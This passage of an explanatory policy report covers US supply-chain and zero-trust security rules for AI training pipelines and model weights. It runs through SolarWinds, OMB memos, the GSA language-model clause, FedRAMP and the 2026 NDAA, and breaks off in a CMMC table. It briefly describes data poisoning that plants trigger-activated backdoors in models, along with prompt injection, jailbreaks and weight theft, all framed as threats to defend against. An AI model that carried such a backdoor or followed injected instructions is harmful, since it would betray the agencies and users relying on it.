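# Software supply-chain and zero-trust security requirements for AI systems and training pipelines

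## What the rules protect: software supply chains, zero trust and the parts of an AI pipeline

Software supply-chain security protects a program during development and delivery. The supply chain includes everything and everyone that contributes to the program before it reaches its user, including code, libraries written by other programmers, the tools that turn code into a finished product, and the suppliers behind them. Zero trust is an approach to access control in which no user or machine gets access to a computer system merely because it is already inside the network. Governments have written both ideas into rules for the software they use and buy, mostly after break-ins that had nothing to do with AI. The rules also apply to AI developers because they write code, run it on networked machines and sell the result as software.

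The rules suit products that engineers write and other engineers can read. They fit AI systems less well, because the most valuable part of an AI system is its model weights, a file of numbers produced by training rather than written by engineers.

### The SolarWinds compromise

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion program, widely used by US federal agencies, lets administrators monitor and manage their networks. Intruders got into the company's own network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. The intrusion led to what GAO defines as a software supply-chain attack, in which an attacker breaks into a vendor and corrupts its software before the vendor sends it out,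 and the software then compromises the customers.

Programmers at a company like SolarWinds keep their source code in a repository, and an automated build compiles it into the product that customers install. SolarWinds reported in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the intruders never changed the repository but planted a small program on the build server. *SUNSPOT*, by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes how that program worked. Once a second, it checked the running processes for Microsoft's build tool. When it found the tool, it confirmed that the product being built was Orion. It then compared the files' digital fingerprints, because a mismatch could have broken the build and led developers to investigate. Before the compiler read one of the source files, the program copied that file and replaced it with an altered version. It restored the original when the build ended.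 The altered file contained SUNBURST, code that gave the intruders remote access to any machine running it.

The attackers had rehearsed in October 2019 with test code. From February 2020 they put malicious code into the product, and SolarWinds signed the tainted builds and sent them out through its ordinary update process, as Krebs on Security (2021) recounted. A cryptographic signature shows who issued a file and that it has not changed since it was signed. Customers who checked the signature could not detect the malicious code, because it was added before SolarWinds signed the builds. Reading every line in the repository would not have revealed it either.

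Customers could download the affected versions from late March to early June 2020. Once installed, SUNBURST lay dormant for about two weeks, then sent details of the system to the attackers, who chose which victims to pursue. A security firm found the first evidence in November. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimated that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the download, and others ran it on a server with no internet access, where the code could not contact the attackers. A sample of domain-lookup records suggested that very few of the remaining servers exchanged any traffic with the attackers.

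The company inferred the smaller number from a sample and had good reason to want a low figure, but its estimate roughly matches the government's count. Fox (2021), in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*, quoted a White House official who said the hack had compromised at least nine agencies and about 100 private companies. By either count, the attackers exploited well under 1% of the customers they could have reached, and they chose those with intelligence value.

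### Executive Order 14028 and zero trust

Nine agencies had followed normal security advice by installing a genuine update from an established supplier, so better habits among buyers would not have helped much. The US government turned its attention to how suppliers build software, and on 12 May 2021 President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021).

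GAO says the SolarWinds compromise prompted the order "in part", which seems right. The order doesn't name SolarWinds. Its closest reference is in section 5, which directs a new review board to start with the events that led to an emergency coordination group in December 2020. The White House fact sheet *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) makes the connection explicit. It lists SolarWinds beside attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email server and the ransomware that had just shut the Colonial fuel pipeline. Of the three, only SolarWinds was a supply-chain attack. Officials had been drafting the order for months, and The Record's *How Biden's new executive order plans to prevent another SolarWinds attack* described it as aimed more at the next SolarWinds than at the next Colonial Pipeline.

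The order opens by stating that trust in digital infrastructure should be "proportional to how trustworthy and transparent that infrastructure is". It adds that incremental improvement will not be enough, that federal systems must set the example, and that private firms must build and operate their products securely. Section 4 turns this policy into practices for suppliers, including separate environments for building software, records of provenance (where a file came from and how it was made), and attestation (a signed statement by the producer that it follows the named practices). Section 4 also lists a software bill of materials, or SBOM, a machine-readable list of a product's components that the order compares to the ingredients on a food label.

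Some of these practices would not have stopped the attack that prompted them. An SBOM would not have revealed SUNBURST, because it sat inside one of SolarWinds' own files and added no new component to list. Separating build environments would have come closer to stopping the attack. SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate credentials and compares the results, so an intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection.

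Zero trust addresses a different problem, which is how to limit an intruder who has already got in. The older approach defended the network's perimeter and trusted whatever was inside, so anyone who broke through could move freely between machines. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker is already present. The system does not trust a request simply because of its network location or because the organisation owns the device. It checks both the requester and the device before opening a session, and grants only the access the task needs. Requesters include programs as well as people, which matters in a computing cluster, where most requests come from automated jobs. Rose and colleagues treat zero trust as a set of principles to adopt step by step, and expect most organisations to run it alongside perimeter defences. Executive Order 14028 gave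 the head of each agency 60 days to draw up a plan for zero trust.

### Law, contract, standard and guidance

An executive order instructs the agencies under the president, so Executive Order 14028 reaches software companies indirectly, through federal purchasing. Section 4(k) says the White House budget office must require agencies to follow the new guidelines when they buy software. Under section 4(n), the Secretary of Homeland Security must recommend contract language to the council that maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for federal purchasing. The council may then amend the rulebook. If it does, contracting officers put the new terms into contracts. The White House described this approach as using federal purchasing power to move the market.

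Security requirements differ in what makes them binding and on whom. A law, whether a statute or a regulation made under one, binds everyone within its scope regardless of consent, and the state can enforce it. A contract term binds the firm that signed the contract. A standard is a technical text precise enough for an assessor to check a firm against, but it is not binding until a law or a contract refers to it. Guidance is advice. For example, private organisations may use or ignore the zero-trust document by Rose and colleagues, which comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body.

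NIST also publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a list of development practices for software producers in general. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), NIST's supplement to the SSDF for AI, describes itself as a starting point for planning and warns against using it as a checklist. Both documents are voluntary for a private firm, but if the firm signs a contract that requires one of them, it has a duty to its customer to comply.

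### Two developers

A firm might download an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tune it on its own customer data using a rented computing cluster, and sell the result to a civilian agency and the Pentagon. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. "Open-weight" means that anyone may download them, whether or not the original developer has published the training data and code. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset.

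Even this small business involves several parties with different duties. Booth and colleagues distinguish producers of AI models, producers of systems that use those models, and acquirers of those systems. The example firm is both a model producer, because fine-tuning counts as model development, and a system producer. Its two customers are acquirers. The upstream developer of the original model may have no contract with the firm beyond a licence, and the cluster's owner controls machines that the firm can't inspect. Booth and colleagues suggest that an acquirer agree with the other parties on who performs each practice and how each will attest to it. That is hard when the upstream developer doesn't know the buyer exists. The two customers also come under different rules, because the order's definition of civilian agencies excludes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies,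 and its requirements do not apply directly to national security systems.

A frontier developer, one that builds some of the most capable models of its time, is in nearly the opposite position. It trains from scratch, so it chooses the data, writes much of the training code and can keep records from the first day. It also holds weights that nobody else has, so theft is a bigger concern for it than the problems it may have inherited, which are the example firm's main worry.

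### From raw data to a served model

Both developers use a training pipeline, the sequence of steps, machines and accounts that turns raw data and code into a finished model. Each step produces an artefact that somebody has to protect. Engineers collect and clean data, write or borrow code, and set the configuration for a training run. The run adjusts the model's weights over many rounds and saves copies of them along the way. After testing, the final weights go to machines that answer users' requests.

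Data resembles other third-party components in that it often comes from outside, and a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that the download matches what the publisher posted. In March 2026 the cyber agencies of eight countries issued joint advice on this, and New Zealand's NCSC, in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, cautions that a checksum cannot reveal changes made before publication. SolarWinds' customers had the same problem with signatures. But training data shapes the behaviour of the whole model, whereas a false entry in an ordinary database produces a wrong answer about that entry. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means placing material in the training set so that the resulting model misbehaves. The result may be a backdoor, which in a model means hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.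 Booth and colleagues call the general problem a blurring of the boundary between code and data.

Code and libraries are the most familiar part of an AI pipeline, and existing rules fit them best. Like other software, training frameworks have bugs, dependencies and impostor packages. New Zealand's NCSC notes that in 2024 attackers compromised a published AI library, and its users unknowingly installed cryptocurrency-mining malware with it.

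Configuration files specify which datasets a run reads and in what proportion, which filters it applies, and how fast it adjusts the weights. Engineers can read these files and track their versions as they do with source code. But a one-line edit can switch a run to a different dataset, and the resulting change in the model's behavior may not appear until weeks later.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, like a backup or a nightly build, saved during training so that the run can resume after a crash. Late checkpoints are nearly finished models, so guarding the final file protects very little if the developer leaves the checkpoints on shared storage.

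The final weights are the part of the pipeline most like a compiled program, since machines can run them but people cannot easily read them. Analysts can recover readable code from some compiled programs, but not from weights. When CrowdStrike's analysts compared SUNBURST's source code with code recovered from a compiled copy of Orion, the two were nearly identical, and a specialist could follow what each function did. Booth and colleagues warn that some models are so complex that nobody can easily inspect them thoroughly. The NCSC judges that methods for explaining a model's workings can help to reveal tampering, but that the field is still developing. A buyer can test a model on many inputs and still miss the one that triggers a backdoor.

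A weights file can also carry ordinary malware, in the packaging around the numbers or hidden among them, which runs when someone loads the file. This malware is separate from any backdoor in the model's behaviour. File formats that hold only numbers and no executable code greatly reduce the risk of malware in the packaging, but they don't protect against backdoors.

A model's history is also difficult to trace. Version control can track the code that defines a model, but training and fine-tuning produce the weights, and Booth and colleagues concede that developers cannot fully track everything that went into them. They advise developers to document which parts of a model their secure practices do not cover. For the example firm, that would include most of the model's development before the firm downloaded it.

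A model's value is also concentrated in its weights. A rival with Orion's source code would still have to build, maintain and support a product, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The example firm's original weights are public, so they are worth nothing to a thief. The fine-tuned version is worth stealing both for its abilities and because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a model, which in this case belongs to customers.

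Serving software loads the weights and passes users' requests to them. It is a web service and needs the usual updates, access control and monitoring. It differs from other web services in that users address the system in plain language, so a hostile instruction can arrive as an ordinary sentence. The supplement by Booth and colleagues does not cover deployment and operation, so a firm that follows it fully still needs other rules for this last stage.

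### Theft, tampering and interruption

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, integrity and availability, which are threatened by theft, tampering and interruption respectively. The three incidents on the White House's list illustrate these harms. The Exchange flaws opened mailboxes to intruders, SolarWinds shipped an altered product, and Colonial Pipeline stopped delivering fuel. One attack can cause more than one of these harms. The SolarWinds attackers tampered with software in order to spy, and GAO adds that the same access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

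| Artefact | Theft | Tampering | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Customer records in a stranger's hands | Poisoned examples that change the model's behaviour | Loss of the only cleaned copy |
| Code and libraries | Exposure of training methods | A malicious package or an altered build | A dependency that breaks or disappears |
| Configuration | A recipe for repeating the run | A disabled filter or a swapped dataset | A run that nobody can repeat |
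| Checkpoints | A nearly finished model | An altered copy from which training resumes | Loss of all work since the previous save |
| Final weights | The model itself | A backdoor, or malware in the file | No service until someone restores a good copy |
| Serving software | Users' queries, and a route to the weights | Altered answers | An outage for every customer |

A measure against one harm can leave another unaddressed or make it worse. Spare copies of a checkpoint shorten an interruption, but each copy could also be stolen. Encryption protects against theft but not against poisoned data, which the developer encrypts along with the rest. Signing the final weights guards against later changes, but weights compromised before signing will still carry a valid signature, as SolarWinds' compromised updates did.

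## What US civilian agencies can require of an AI supplier

A civilian agency buying an AI system in late 2026 may ask its supplier for most of the evidence that Executive Order 14028 called for, but no government-wide rule requires it to do so. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued such a rule in September 2022 and withdrew it in January 2026. Separate rules now cover AI purchases, and they deal mainly with the government's data and the model's answers.

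### The attestation form

OMB's first memo, M-22-18, required agencies to use software only from producers that had attested to following NIST's guidance on secure development, chiefly the SSDF. The requirement covered ordinary programs, cloud services and products containing software, if the producer had developed them or released a major new version after the memo's date. A producer that could not attest to every practice could still sell to an agency if it listed the gaps, described how it was limiting the risk in the meantime, and provided a plan for closing them. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM, or for an outside assessment if the software was critical enough.

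In June 2023, a second memo, M-23-16, postponed the deadlines until a common form was ready and narrowed the duty to attest. Only the producer of the finished product had to attest, not the makers of its components. Agencies needed no attestation for open-source software they obtained directly, or for free proprietary products such as web browsers. An agency that downloaded an open-weight model would therefore probably have needed no attestation from the model's developer. If it had bought the fine-tuned version from the example firm, only the firm would have had to attest.

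The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian agencies' networks, published the common form in March 2024. The supplier's chief executive, or someone else with authority to bind the company, confirmed that the company built the software in a secured environment, made a good-faith effort to keep its source-code supply chain trustworthy, kept provenance records and checked the product for vulnerabilities. A knowingly false statement could be a crime. But the form dealt with code, so a signatory could complete it truthfully for an AI product without accounting for the training data that shaped the model's behaviour.

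Attestation also depended on the supplier's word. A company in SolarWinds' position in early 2020 might have signed in good faith, not knowing that intruders were on its build server. President Biden tried to add some checking through Executive Order 14144, signed on 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. The order said that some suppliers committed to good practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws unrepaired. It proposed new contract terms requiring suppliers to send CISA machine-readable attestations, supporting evidence and a list of their civilian-agency customers. CISA would check every attestation for completeness and examine a sample more closely. The government would publish the results and could refer failures to the Attorney General.

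Those terms were never included in a contract. On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which removed them but kept NIST's work on updating the SSDF. M-22-18 remained in force, so agencies still had to collect the forms, but without the central checking that Biden's order had planned. The new order also directed the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence to include AI vulnerabilities and compromises in their existing systems for tracking such problems, but this provision places no duty on suppliers.

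### What M-26-05 requires and what it leaves optional

OMB's director, Russell Vought, rescinded both memos on 23 January 2026 through M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). The new memo places two firm duties on agencies, which must keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies and processes for both that match their own risks and missions. Under the memo, each agency "should" also validate its providers' security based on a comprehensive risk assessment, and the agency head is ultimately responsible for what runs on the network.

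The memo's other measures are optional. Agencies may keep using the attestation form, and they may require producers by contract to supply a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, Vought advises them to specify an SBOM of the environment running in production. The memo also points to the SSDF, CISA's draft list of what an SBOM should contain, and a CISA framework for listing hardware components.

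M-26-05 does not mention AI. It names the SSDF but not the AI supplement by Booth and colleagues, which an agency may also adopt. It is also unclear how much detail an inventory needs about an AI product. An agency could list a chat assistant by its product name and consider the duty met, even if the supplier replaced the underlying model several times a year. An agency that wants to know which model it is using has to require that in its own policy.

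Vought justified the change mainly by arguing that M-22-18 had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that it had diverted agencies from requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. The complaint about hardware is right, since the form covered only software. "Unproven" is also fair, because a form that nobody verifies produces little evidence of whether it works. But Vought gives no figures for the burden or the security work it displaced.

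One argument for keeping the form is that dropping it creates more work for agencies and suppliers. A small agency can collect a standard form much more easily than it can design an assurance policy, and a supplier with twenty agency customers may now receive twenty different questionnaires. Executive Order 14144 was also based on a complaint close to Vought's, that promises on paper had not produced secure software, but it called for the government to check the promises. Industry opinion is self-interested on both sides, since companies that sell SBOM generators, code scanners and compliance advice gain from a mandate, while software producers pay for it.

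Neither M-26-05 nor Executive Order 14306 revoked Executive Order 14028. Section 4(k) of the older order, which directs OMB to require agencies to comply with NIST's guidelines, therefore still stands and is hard to reconcile with making those guidelines optional. The conflict has little practical effect for a supplier, because the order expressly gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

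### The GSA clause for language models

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can order from, including a large catalogue of commercial products called the Multiple Award Schedule, so its contract terms can apply to purchases across much of the government. GSA circulated drafts of an AI clause in January and March 2026 and published a version for comment on 17 June. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected the June version to apply across GSA's government-wide contracts. In the June notice, GSA (2026) called the subject complex and said it wanted comments before deciding how to proceed.

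GSA chose the faster route of a class deviation, which departs from an agency's normal purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. Covington's *Inside Government Contracts* gives 28 September as the date of the final text and 19 October as its effective date. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts. The deviation remains policy until GSA rescinds it or replaces it through formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add the clause to the Schedule in November.

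The clause applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, or a product in which an LLM is a material feature, and when government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), lists chatbots, agentic systems and LLM-enabled document tools among the products covered. The clause normally doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of an LLM. It also doesn't cover other kinds of models, such as one that only sorts satellite images, even though attackers could poison or steal them in the same way.

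**Data.** The clause protects what agencies put into a model, what they get out of it, and "government usage context", which means records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. Records count even if they are revealing only in combination. For example, a month of questions about a shipping route from one office could reveal an investigation even if no single question did. Hosting, support and security companies may access government data only as far as the contract requires. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button.

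The June draft went further on ownership and training. PubKGroup, a procurement news service, summarised it as giving the government ownership of all its data and of custom developments, and as prohibiting contractors from using government data to train models or for other commercial purposes. Will does not mention either rule among the changes GSA made afterwards, but GSA said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison, so a buyer should check the final wording before relying on either. The ownership rule could matter a great deal for a model fine-tuned on agency data, because "custom developments" might include the resulting weights.

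A **flow-down** is a contract term that the main contractor must also impose on its subcontractors. The June draft assigned duties by role, such as developer or operator. The final clause applies them to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the LLM. Nvidia, which publishes models and sells chips, had argued in its comments that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". Main contractors must use best efforts to vet their subcontractors and must show compliance through flow-downs, subcontractors' attestations and records of their checks. M-26-05 made attestation optional for software in general, but the clause brings it back in a narrower form for LLMs.

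Defining subcontractors by whether they handle government data makes sense for a confidentiality clause, but it leaves out the early stages of the supply chain. The upstream developer of the example firm's model never sees government data. The owner of the rented cluster doesn't either, if the firm finished fine-tuning before the sale and serves the model from other machines. Either could have introduced a backdoor, but they aren't subcontractors under the clause.

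**Foreign control.** GSA softened its position on foreign models between drafts. The March version banned foreign AI (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The June version instead asked contractors to maximise their use of US-controlled models. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In response, the final clause distinguishes three kinds of openness.

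| Category | What is public | Must the contractor pass the foreign-control terms down? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Architecture, weights, code, and the datasets for training, validation and testing | No |
| Open-weight model | The weights, without the training code and data | Yes, where flow-down applies |
| Open-LLM component | Source code that anyone may use, study, change and redistribute | No |

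The exception depends on whether outsiders can inspect the model's origins, wherever its developer is based. That has some logic, because buyers can search published datasets for poisoned examples, which they can't do with weights alone. But few buyers could search a full training set, and a clean result would not prove that the model has no backdoor. If a developer publishes a model's weights and training code but keeps its data private, the model also fits neither the definition of a fully open model nor that of an open-weight model.

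The example firm built its model from an open-weight model, so the firm gets no exception, but it can't impose the terms on the upstream developer because that developer isn't a subcontractor. The firm should expect its contracting officer to ask who made and controls the original model, and should find this out before it bids.

**The model's behaviour.** A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's final clause mostly drops that phrase. The clause calls for contractors to use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when it answers factual questions, and requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty. The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor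 has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails or the quality of its answers.

Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, collected reactions to this part of the text. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that "ideological" could mean very different things to different people. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw improvements but still feared that some terms would keep technology companies out of the federal market. McSherry's objection is strong because a vendor cannot test for an undefined defect. For security, though, the open-ended right to test is one of the more useful terms in the clause, because it gives an agency a contractual basis for running its own tests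 for hidden behaviour, which the attestation form never did. The duty to report changes helps less against tampering, since a contractor can report only what it has noticed.

Neither Will nor Wiley describes any term on how a developer must protect its model weights or training runs. The clause's title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", also suggests a focus on data. A contractor could keep every query confidential while leaving its model checkpoints on shared storage.

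GSA's terms do not automatically apply when an agency buys through its own contract. OMB's April 2025 memo on buying AI, M-25-22, addresses some of the same issues for civilian agencies generally. It tells them to write contracts that prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent.

### FedRAMP authorisation for cloud services

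If the supplier runs the model in the cloud and agency staff reach it over the internet, the service also comes under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). GSA runs the programme, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. It is meant to let many agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud provider's service. Agencies must presume that the assessment is adequate, but each still decides whether to authorise the service for its own use.

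In the traditional FedRAMP process, the provider draws a boundary around the machines, software and connections that handle federal information. It then applies security controls from NIST's general catalogue, with more controls for services where a breach would do more damage. An independent assessor tests the controls, and the provider keeps reporting on vulnerabilities and significant changes after authorisation. In 2025 GSA began a faster route called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with evidence that machines can check. That August, GSA gave priority to conversational AI services meant for routine use by federal staff.

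FedRAMP goes further than M-26-05 because its controls are conditions of authorisation. At the moderate level, they include developer testing, control of software changes, and supply-chain risk management. A supplier that hosts a model for an agency must satisfy an assessor on all these points. If it instead delivers the weights for the agency to run on its own machines, it needs no FedRAMP authorisation, and the agency must assess the installation itself.

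The boundary also limits what an authorisation shows about an AI system. Access controls, encryption and logging inside the boundary protect the copy of the weights that serves federal users. A training cluster that never handles federal information can stay outside, along with the checkpoints and the original weights. A frontier developer might keep one well-guarded copy of its model in a government cloud region and a dozen others under weaker protection elsewhere. The authorisation would be accurate even though a thief could steal the model by taking one of the less protected copies.

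Authorisation also provides little evidence of how the model behaves. An assessor can confirm that only approved staff may replace the weights file and that the system records each replacement, but neither control would detect a backdoor already in the file when it arrived.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

The government also worries that the most capable models can help attackers break into computer systems. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues summarise its main steps in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a client briefing from the law firm Skadden. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency, decides whether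 a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. The next step would be a limited release to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Levi and colleagues, lawyers who advise AI developers, predict that those who stay out may be at a disadvantage when they compete for government contracts, but the order itself sets no penalty. They also report that some commentators consider the voluntary approach a step towards stricter regulation, while others consider it too weak for the threat.

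The administration completed the framework by early August, close to the deadline. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), the official who confirmed this gave no details. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described many of the details as confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check reports that the framework exempts open-weight models. An exemption would remove the government's preview where it might matter most, since a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

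The order does address the security of the models themselves, by making the government's early access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These protections reassure developers that officials will not leak a model, but they don't require a developer to protect the weights it keeps on its own cluster. If the unpublished framework contains such a requirement, it applies only to companies that choose to take part.

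Other parts of the order impose mandatory duties on agencies. It directs CISA to issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must follow, to speed up the defence of their systems. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Suppliers may be affected when an agency has to patch or disconnect their products quickly, but neither measure sets a standard for how they train models.

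### What the example firm's customer can demand

Suppose the civilian agency orders the example firm's fine-tuned model through a GSA contract containing the new clause, and the firm hosts the model. The agency can require FedRAMP authorisation for the service. The clause also lets it enforce the limits on government data, test or suspend the model, and ask for the firm's records on its subcontractors. The June order probably adds no requirements, because a modest fine-tune of a public 70-billion-parameter model is unlikely to qualify as a covered frontier model.

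The agency's own assurance policy determines whether it gets more. M-26-05 allows it to require the attestation form and, on request, an SBOM, including one for the production environment. The agency could usefully state that the attestation covers fine-tuning as well as the serving code, and cite the supplement by Booth and colleagues, since the standard form does neither. It could also require the supplier to name the exact upstream model and version, provide a checksum for the weights it delivers, and report when it replaces them.

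The agency needs to draft its own terms to protect the weights and the training cluster. It might ask who could log in to the rented cluster during fine-tuning, how many copies of the weights exist and where, and when the firm will delete old checkpoints. These questions become more urgent if the firm later fine-tunes the model on the agency's records, because a thief might then extract those records from the weights. The firm can refuse the terms or charge more. Federal purchasing law also favours customary commercial terms for commercial products, so an agency should be ready to justify terms that no private customer demands.

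The agency still cannot impose requirements directly on the upstream developer. It can require the firm to disclose what it knows about the original model, and can reject the product if the answer is unsatisfactory. If the agency needs evidence about how the original model was trained, it has to choose a supplier whose upstream developer publishes that evidence or will sign an attestation to it.

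## What US defence contracts add

The Pentagon writes security duties into its contracts through an extra set of purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to use these rules for AI. Congress's definition of what suppliers must protect includes model weights and training data, which the civilian purchasing rules leave out. The framework behind the new terms was still to come in July 2026, so most of a defence supplier's duties still come from older rules about the government's own information. The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier it considers a risk, as it did with Anthropic, a leading US AI developer, in March 2026.

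### What sections 1512 and 1513 order

Both provisions belong to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets policy for the Department of Defense (which the administration also calls the Department of War). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy, which must address seven threats. Model serialization attacks hide malware in the packaging of a weights file. Model tampering changes the model itself. Model extraction trains a copy on the model's answers to many queries, so the thief never needs the weights file. The other four are prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that the model reads), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), data leakage and supply-chain attacks.

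This policy governs the department's own conduct. Section 1512 also ordered a review of current practice, with a report to the armed services committees of Congress by 31 August 2026. The report had to cover gaps in protection, the risks from AI software that staff use without authorisation, and any powers or money the department lacked.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI. It also requires the Secretary to amend DFARS, "or take other similar action", so that suppliers must follow the framework.

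The section applies to any AI system that the department acquires and to "all associated components" of its development and deployment. It lists source code, weights, details of methods and algorithms, development data, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. The evaluation software matters because an attacker who alters it can make a tampered model pass its tests. Congress did not name checkpoints, but they fit easily within "all associated components". This definition also covers the training cluster, whereas a FedRAMP authorisation covers only the machines that handle federal information.

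The duties are narrower than the definition of covered technology. They apply only to a "covered entity", which develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology under a contract or other agreement with the department. A company that finished training a model before it signed a contract could argue that it develops nothing under that contract. The upstream developer of an open-weight model usually has no agreement with the department, so its training data can count as covered technology even though no one who has held it had a duty to protect it.

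The framework must address data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring, incident reporting and insider threats. The text describes insider threats as risk "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense". It does not list a developer's own engineers, who can reach the weights long before any officer does. Just before the act passed, Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, took a wider view. Its *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argued that the two sections could help the department prepare for insiders who deliberately build a misaligned model or poison its training data. The list is not exhaustive, so the framework could cover such insiders, but whoever drafts the contract terms should name them.

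Protection must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk if someone steals the technology or tampers with it. Those two risks can diverge. A model that sorts spare-parts requests may be worth little to a thief and still do serious damage if an enemy alters it. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for systems used in intelligence, military command and weapons. For a frontier developer, that could mean running a commercial training cluster under something close to the rules for a classified network. Congress did not say which models belong in the top tier, and left the choice to risk assessments and threat reporting. (RAND's security levels for model weights, which a later section explains, are a more detailed attempt at the same kind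 of scale.)

The Secretary must also fit the requirements to each supplier's task, so that a company that only hosts a model does not carry a developer's duties. The Secretary must weigh the security the requirements add against how much they would slow AI development, and it is uncertain how the Pentagon will strike that balance. In *The NDAA* (2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI cite a January 2026 strategy memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and suggest that Congress may have to press the department to take security risks seriously. Kraus, in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026), is more hopeful about cybersecurity, seeing it as a rare area of AI safety where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, since Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes secure use. Both readings can be right,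 because a department that values security in principle may still refuse a control that delays a model by three months.

The act became law on 18 December 2025, so the 180 days ran out on 16 June 2026. By then the department was due to produce the section 1512 policy and give Congress the progress update required by section 1513. The framework itself has no deadline, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out. Writing in July, Basumallik and colleagues list the June date but do not report that the department delivered anything, and they treat the framework as still to come. Neither their account nor the other published analyses of the act confirm that the policy, the update or the August report exists. This is weak evidence that the department missed its deadlines, because the update and the report go to congressional committees and the act does not require anyone to publish them.

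### CMMC and the information it protects

Congress told the Pentagon to build the framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether defence contractors follow the security rules in their contracts. It has three levels, which depend on the information a contractor handles.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks, as designed |
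|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: non-public material supplied or produced under a contract | 15 basic practices | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in programmes that state-backed attackers are most likely to target | The same 110, plus 24 stricter ones | Government assessors, every three years |

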